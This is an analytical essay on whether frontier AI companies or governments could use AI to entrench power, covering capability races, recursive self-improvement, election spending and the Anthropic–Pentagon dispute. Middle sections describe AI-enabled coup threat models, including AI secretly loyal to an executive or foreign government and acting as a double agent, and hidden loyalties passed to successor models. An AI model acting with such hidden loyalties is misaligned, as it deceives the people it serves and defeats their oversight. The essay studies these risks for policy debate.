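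The nine-month calculation sets no separate limit on electricity or raw materials, though factories that double every month would need supplies of both to double too. Davidson discusses energy mainly in relation to space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that captured the rest could make a temporary lead last. He also assumes that no government intervenes while the company expands. He calls the outcome unlikely but "surprisingly plausible", though the arithmetic is better evidence that it is unlikely than that it is plausible.

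But a company could threaten its government without outgrowing the world economy. Cotra's argument requires a decisive lead only in the capabilities that matter for security, which would take far less physical construction.

### How close the race is now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

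These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model sometimes takes the lead from its own earlier one. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead in December 2025 with 154.7. Three more OpenAI models then led in turn, ending with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 in April 2026. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, too close to GPT-5.5 Pro to say which was better. OpenAI had therefore led as a company for about six months, more than three times as long as the median model, though its lead was at one time less than half a point. By November 2026 newer models from the same two companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

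No company has pulled far ahead of its rivals so far. This could be because b is zero or negative, or because b is positive but copying cancels out its effect. It doesn't refute Cotra, because she expects the gap to open only once AI does most of the research.

Open-weight models, which anyone can run without the maker's permission, are also close behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These lags are short at today's pace, but if capability doubled every month and followers sped up only when they reached the same level themselves, a four-month lead would mean 16 times the capability and a seven-month lead 128 times.

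The open-weight lag also limits how a leader can profit from its position. A speaker in an 80,000 Hours interview with the policy researcher Anton Leicht points out that a company has only four months to sell an exclusive model if a free one then undercuts it.

Defenders may care more about the lag in hacking ability, which Epoch AI's Alexander Barry put at six to seven months in October. That month, he and his colleagues used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model behind the frontier, to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. This supports Cotra's view that AI forces defenders to move faster. But a browser maker could respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which doesn't require AI as strong as the attacker's.

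### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

The laboratories have published some measurements of how much AI helps their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from people writing code by hand, through chatbots that produced short snippets, to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several figures:

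- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

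More recently, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

Several of these figures measure how much AI the laboratories use, and a researcher who spends twice as much on agents doesn't necessarily discover twice as much. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery too. The laboratories are also measuring the usefulness of a product they sell.

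Outside tests have shown weaker results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, set six models to work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The models had budgets of up to $10,000 and started from a record that was already highly optimised. They made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. In November Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many observers think such agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

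Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to test whether the feedback sustains itself. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing power to reach the same capability. Higher efficiency makes models better, better models add to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency again. Progress accelerates without extra staff or chips, which corresponds to b above 0, if

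(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the last term at 6.5, meaning the index rises 6.5 points each time efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

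Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Even if Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, their productivity grew by only about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The whole product is then about 0.6. For it to exceed 1, the researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

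The 6.5 figure implies that an eightfold lead in efficiency would be worth about 13.5 points on the index, or roughly a year of recent progress. That is a large commercial advantage. But governments did not become helpless against AI between 2025 and 2026, so a company would probably need a considerably bigger lead to overpower a government.

Cunningham and colleagues don't find their result very reassuring, because the 9% is an average over 15 months and they think the effect has been growing. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the paper, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

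An acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each taking half of the computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency doubles, and then progress slows to the pace of the step that AI can't improve. Shortages of chips for experiments or of good training data could have a similar effect. So progress might not accelerate even at a laboratory that had automated all its research.

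Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. If they are right, Cotra's fear about hacking is more realistic than her fear about new weapons. A computer can quickly check whether a hacking attempt worked, so a company with a narrow lead could still be dangerous online. New weapons need physical tests, which take longer.

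Forecasters disagree widely. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the rate of growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, and a laboratory could automate its research without progress accelerating, so we can't infer from his estimate how likely a runaway lead is.

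### Company budgets and state budgets

A leading company can also use money to extend its lead, because better AI helps it earn or raise more and then buy more chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

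The US federal government spends around $7 trillion a year, about 175 times as much as Anthropic. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would overtake the federal budget in less than four years. Within six years it would exceed world output, which is impossible, so the growth has to slow. The trend can't be used to predict when, and it could be before the company is as large as a medium-sized state or well after.

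No company yet earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Even a company that passed 1% would control less than its income suggests, because much of an AI developer's income goes to chipmakers and cloud providers. Its budget is also less secure than a state's. A government can raise taxes, but outside investors finance much of what the AI laboratories spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and those investors can change their minds.

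Budgets are a poor guide to who could overpower whom. Many states that spend less than $40 billion a year have courts and armies, which Anthropic lacks. But a company that had the AI Cotra describes could threaten a state with a much larger budget than its own, because its AI could do work that the state would have to pay people to do.

### Whether a government would let it happen

Governments have many ways to stop a company before it gets that far. Data centres stand on land that a state controls and mostly depend on electricity grids that it regulates. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. Courts can freeze a company's assets, and police can arrest its directors. Local opposition alone can slow the industry. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In June,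 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company complied.

Cotra would answer that the state's force will come to depend on AI. If an army plans and fights with one company's systems, an order to seize that company's data centres has to pass through those systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects robot armies commanded by superintelligent AI to hold the real power eventually. Davidson adds that a company could delay government action by lobbying, fighting competition cases in court and making the government too reliant on its services to risk disrupting them.

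These replies work only once the state has become dependent. Today soldiers and police officers take orders from people, so a government that acted early would very probably win. But it might not know when to act, because a company can keep its best model to itself. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold during a six-month court case.

Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The president's officials might then decide what values the most capable models have and when companies can release them. Nationalisation does seem more likely than private supremacy in the United States, because the government has the means and, as Davidson notes, a strong national security motive. But the government would still need a nationalised company's staff and AI, at least at first, and might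 struggle to tell whether either was following its orders.

Nationalisation would not necessarily spread power more widely either. Rose Hadshar of Forethought has set out a scenario, summarised by 80,000 Hours, in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and then the world. Nationalisation would replace those executives with government officials, a prospect Linch also finds concerning.

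Other countries may act before it is clear whether the company or its government is in charge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. A foreign government that feared an American company's lead would have much the same reason to attack its data centres whether the company or Washington controlled them. It could not nationalise the company, so it would have fewer peaceful ways to respond than the US government.

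## How control by a few companies or officials could become permanent

Whichever executives or officials end up controlling the most capable AI will need a way to stay in control. Rulers have so far stayed in power only while enough soldiers followed orders, officials carried out policies, and workers produced something to tax. Any of these people can refuse, and a ruler can fall if enough of them do.

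On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. Lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

Companies, too, depend on their employees' cooperation. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. If AI could have done those employees' jobs, the executives would have had less reason to listen to them.

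Automation matters here because it reduces the number of people who can refuse an illegal order. Suppose a president needs 100 officers to carry out such an order, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. If each has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. If AI does the work of all 100, no officer can stop the order by refusing.

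Human officers watch what their colleagues do, so they may all obey an order or all refuse it, and one refusal often isn't enough to stop it. A ruler may need to automate only the posts where a refusal would stop the order, not the whole army, to escape the check that officers provide. Developers could restore some of that check by training AI to obey the law, if they and their governments wanted this.

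### When people stop being useful to those in power

Governments also look after people partly because they need them. Healthy, educated workers pay more tax, and companies that want skilled staff have to pay them well. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful actors will lose this incentive once AI can do most jobs. It compares this to the resource curse, in which countries that depend on oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens. A government that drew its revenue from a few AI companies would gain little financially from building schools.

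Resource wealth doesn't determine how rulers behave, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and both had autocrats who had held power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and its people have done very well. AI could still be worse than oil, because an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army, and AI could do those jobs.

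One early sign of the intelligence curse would be a change in where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies provided as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments would depend much less on taxing workers.

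Kulveit and colleagues (2025) start from the same loss of usefulness in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well because they depended on people to function. As AI takes over the work, competition rewards companies and governments that leave out slow human decision-makers. People could lose control this way without anyone planning a takeover or any AI seeking power. Drago and Laine worry mainly about a small elite that keeps control while everyone else loses it, but Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could eventually lose control as well.

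*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes this last step, assuming that AI does what its owners want. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own the capital and collect the income from it. Truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were losing control, and the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could agree to stop it. Under the same assumption, the notes estimate that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as power becoming extremely concentrated among a few people.

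That ratio is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is persuasive. An owner who is about to lose control has a strong motive to prevent it and more means to do so than anyone else. This is little comfort to most people, who would already have lost their own influence.

### How a small group could seize power

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes concentration of power as a systemic risk, one that emerges from many decisions without anyone intending it. But people have often seized power on purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to one person, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

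AI that is openly loyal to one person would be the simplest to use. A head of state could insist that the armed forces buy systems that obey him personally, even when that breaks the law. A chief executive could give similar instructions to the AI that runs most of a company, leaving little that its directors and engineers could refuse to do. Both would use a legitimate office to escape the limits that come with it.

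Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. An AI system might appear to serve its customer while secretly favouring somebody else, such as an executive at the developer, an official who oversaw the project or a foreign government. Cotra, for example, fears that a company could sell the state AI systems that act as double agents. If developers use AI to build its successors, a hidden loyalty could also pass from one model to the next. An army that buys all its AI from one developer would be especially exposed, because every system it owns could have the same loyalty.

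A few people could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Executives could do this by keeping their best model inside the company. Officials could do it by classifying a project or ordering a developer to serve only them.

Officials may be better placed than executives to seize power, since they already command soldiers and can claim legal authority. Executives are likely to understand the systems better and may know before anyone else what the newest ones can do. Each would probably need the other's help at first, which is a safeguard because either could expose the plan.

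Measures that limit the power of company executives can strengthen government officials, and vice versa. If a government put all frontier AI under a single ministry, for example, it would reduce the danger from executives but give a future minister exclusive access to the technology. Independent inspection would help guard against abuse by either group, provided that neither the company nor the ministry chose the inspectors.

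### Whether AI could preserve an institution's goals

A successful coup doesn't guarantee lasting power, because dictators die, their allies turn on each other, and their successors change course. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI able to do all human work would make it technically possible, though not necessarily likely, for an institution to avoid these problems and pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

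The institution would first need a lasting record of its goals. A written constitution leaves gaps that later judges fill in their own way, but the founders could store an AI that could apply their views to cases they had never imagined. The institution could protect this record from decay by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, the chance that the majority is wrong there is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This works only if errors occur independently in each copy and the institution repairs damaged copies. It does not protect against someone with the authority to change them all.

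The AI would also have to keep acting on those goals. An AI that keeps learning might change its values, as people do. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an original copy for important decisions, or letting many copies with different experiences vote. An institution that wanted more certainty could forbid any inquiry that might lead its AI to question the goals, but this would halt progress in philosophy and perhaps in technology.

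Finally, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has uncontested economic and military dominance, so nobody else is strong enough to overthrow it. It could have gained this position because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up or because one group had pulled far ahead. They argue that such an institution could avoid the usual reasons that governments have fallen, including invasion, rebellion and the deaths of leaders.

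The evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which *AGI and Lock-in* also cites, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, a dictator would gain more from soldiers who could not rebel than from a longer life.

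No company or state meets these conditions today. No company has pulled far ahead of its rivals, and nobody has solved the alignment problem, the difficulty of making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if developers keep building stronger AI without solving this problem, AI with goals they didn't intend could end up in charge.

Entrenchment can matter even if it lasts only decades. If a regime has the same chance q of falling every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − q)^n. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need q to be about 0.00007%. With q at 1%, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, which is most of a lifetime.

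Some lasting institutions would be good. For example, people might want a permanent guarantee of basic rights or democratic elections. An institution that preserves elections leaves people a way to change their rulers, so it does not entrench anyone's power in the sense meant here.

### How much influence AI companies have now

The AI industry spent heavily on the November 2026 US elections. Its largest group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The amounts below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

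| Group | Money | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised | One set of national AI rules, with lighter regulation |
| Public First Action | $80 million raised, half of it from Anthropic | More government oversight of AI |
| Meta's two groups for state elections | $65 million announced | Influence over AI policy in the states |

These sums are small for the companies involved. Anthropic's $40 million is about what it spent on computing and infrastructure every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026, so it could afford to give far more.

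Leading the Future copied a strategy that worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. Its advertisements discuss jobs or immigration and may not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. It also supports both parties, so its influence might survive a change of government. By about June, the three candidates it had spent most to support were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, although several of its main backers were leading donors to Trump's movement.

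Leading the Future's money did not reliably win elections. An affiliated group spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had backed AI regulation, and he lost. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future also claimed victories in four states' primaries. But a group can improve its record by backing likely winners, and the article described the group's Senate candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma as frontrunners.

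In the general election, most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the industry's biggest bet, in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First called the result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though Public First opposed that campaign and had reason to exaggerate. Still, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, had reported a week earlier that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

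Election results can also understate the effect of the spending. One of its aims was to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill without the industry spending anything against her.

Some founders have a more secure kind of power, over their own companies. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction f of the shares has this fraction of the votes:

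10f / (10f + 1 − f)

If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own more than about 9% of the shares have most of the votes. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 14% of Meta's shares and had about 61% of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Palantir has a special class of shares that can keep its three founders' voting power just below half even if they sell much of their stock. Other shareholders can't remove such founders, but a legislature could still regulate their companies or ban unequal voting shares.

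People also move between these companies and governments. In June 2025 the US Army made four senior technology figures lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Palantir's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. In the other direction, Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.

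The NHS's trouble managing its supplier suggests that governments need some of this expertise. But officials may treat a company leniently if they hope to work for it later. We can't tell how often that happens from a few prominent appointments.

### Where lobbying ends and entrenchment begins

Lobbying is an attempt to change what officials decide, while entrenchment removes other people's ability to reverse the decision. Most of the election spending was ordinary lobbying, because candidates with industry money could still lose and companies funded both sides of the argument over regulation.

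The campaign for national rules comes closer to entrenching the companies. Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, has urged Congress to override state AI laws, Common Dreams reports. The industry would then have one legislature to persuade instead of 51, and a state that discovered a harm early could not act on it. But Congress could later change the law, so a national law alone would not entrench the companies.

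A federal law overriding state AI laws might help make a few companies' control permanent if federal agencies then lost the staff who could test AI or run services without it. A later Congress could repeal the law, but it would have to rebuild the agencies before it could enforce anything new. Meanwhile, the companies could argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody else could keep the services running.

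### The case for expecting slower change

Many of these arguments assume that AI will replace people quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, more like electricity. Researchers may invent methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and organisations need longer to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, since even a very capable AI can control only what it has access to. If they are right, soldiers and officials will still be able to refuse orders for a long time.

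They also object to keeping powerful AI from criminals by letting only a few approved developers build it, because governments that did this would concentrate power themselves.

AI adoption has been uneven. Over a third of the English hospital trusts on Palantir's platform had used none of its applications by June 2026, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but OpenAI's researchers have taken up coding agents very quickly. A coup would require automation only in a few institutions, such as the army and police, whose commanders can order people to adopt a system. But those institutions also have good reasons to be cautious, because their mistakes can kill people. The speed at which armies replace soldiers' judgement is therefore more relevant to the risk of a coup than the number of offices that use chatbots.

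In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo and others who had worked on *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general AI existed, and that this stronger AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that AI should not be making important decisions or controlling critical systems. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when stronger AI will arrive and how fast organisations will hand work over to it.

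*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives another reason to worry less about people losing influence gradually. They will understand the problem better as it develops and can use AI to help solve it, whereas a coup might leave no time to respond. This is a good argument for tackling coups first, but a weaker one for postponing work on the slower problem, because people can fix it only while they still have enough influence.

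### How to tell entrenchment from a temporary lead

The observations below concern whether other people can still compete with a company, leave it, regulate it or refuse its orders.

| Sign of a temporary lead | Sign of entrenchment | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals regularly overtake the leader | One company stays ahead even of well-funded rivals | The top spot on Epoch AI's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 |
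| Public bodies change supplier and their services continue | Officials want to leave but find that they can't | Britain's housing ministry replaced Palantir; the NHS put off leaving until 2029 |
| Legislators can oppose the industry and keep their seats | The industry gets its way whichever party wins | Bores lost, but so did many candidates the industry supported |
| Outsiders can test the most capable models | Only a few insiders know what the best models can do | Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, but companies can keep other models to themselves |
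| Force still requires many people's consent | One person can direct an army or police force through AI | Soldiers and police officers still take their orders from people |

An attempt to remove a company is better evidence than any of these signs, because until someone tries, both sides can only guess how hard leaving would be. England's health service is due to make such an attempt by March 2029. If hospitals move to a new system on time and patients notice little, Palantir's position was weaker than ministers believed in 2026. Another extension would suggest that Palantir had become entrenched, especially if the NHS had started preparing early and still could not leave.

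## What a company's own government can force it to do

In February 2026 President Trump gave the US Department of Defense six months to stop using Anthropic's AI, whereas England's health service has more than two years to stop using Palantir. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic immediately. Two courts have disagreed about whether Trump and Hegseth were punishing a critic or protecting the armed forces from an unreliable supplier.

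### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to use the company's AI more widely. Anthropic's policy let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputed.

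That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance because AI can do things with data about Americans that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might rule out very little.

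Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, worried that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He says Anthropic's leaders told him this in December. Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, but a commander would have good reason to dislike needing a supplier's permission during an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the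 second that it is essential.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. In a post on his social network the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two statutes. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

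Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times that. The government could threaten far more revenue than it paid Anthropic itself because Hegseth's order also covered companies that sell to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

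Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The statutes use similar words, but their differences mattered.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
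| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Does the definition cover Anthropic? | No, because open insistence on contract terms is not sabotage | Yes, because Anthropic trains limits into Claude |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Sets aside that designation and stops agencies from carrying out the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

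Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. In court, the government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a later version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had ever planned to do so.

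Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this, along with the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts, as evidence that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that Anthropic had no proper chance to respond. Pentagon rules require the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael did so while negotiating the contract.

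But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. MeriTalk quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, as the United States was by then fighting Iran.

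In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the court's decision on Anthropic's control over the model. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" it might also train Claude not to perform functions the military needed. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". They thought its motives were irrelevant because § 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not necessarily implying bad intent.

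Lin described the limits as purely contractual, while Katsas described them as part of the model. Both can be right, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its ban on mass surveillance, but it also trains Claude to follow certain values, so Claude may refuse a request that the contract allows. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority pointed to past refusals, although Anthropic had resolved them. In one case, the public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version.

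The majority's reading covers too many suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that openly criticizes the ruling, asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough, but this is a weak limit if judges accept those findings as readily as they did here.

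Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision in May, dissented. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since the majority had ruled against Anthropic on that point.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible on the wording of the statutes, but they are much harder to reconcile on free speech. The majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. The timing supports that finding, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished and was designated only after it refused the contract terms. But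 Michael, in his memo for the parallel designation, gave the company's behaviour in the press as a reason. The Pentagon might have designated a company that refused quietly, but its own explanation makes it hard to believe the publicity had no effect.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

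The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The restrictions he described were much wider than the two in Lin's account.

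### What each side could control

Anthropic had final authority over what it would sell, and the government never got Claude from the company on the terms it wanted. But Anthropic had no authority over how the United States fights, and it could not stop the military from doing anything. It couldn't see how soldiers used Claude, and Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers would accept his terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

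The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude overnight either. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports. Elsewhere in the government, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

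The dispute didn't ruin Anthropic either. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the flotation doesn't show that the original bans were harmless, because Lin had blocked them after four weeks. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

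### The order of 12 June

Anthropic refused to comply in the dispute over military contracts, and then sued. But it complied immediately in June, when the government told it to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

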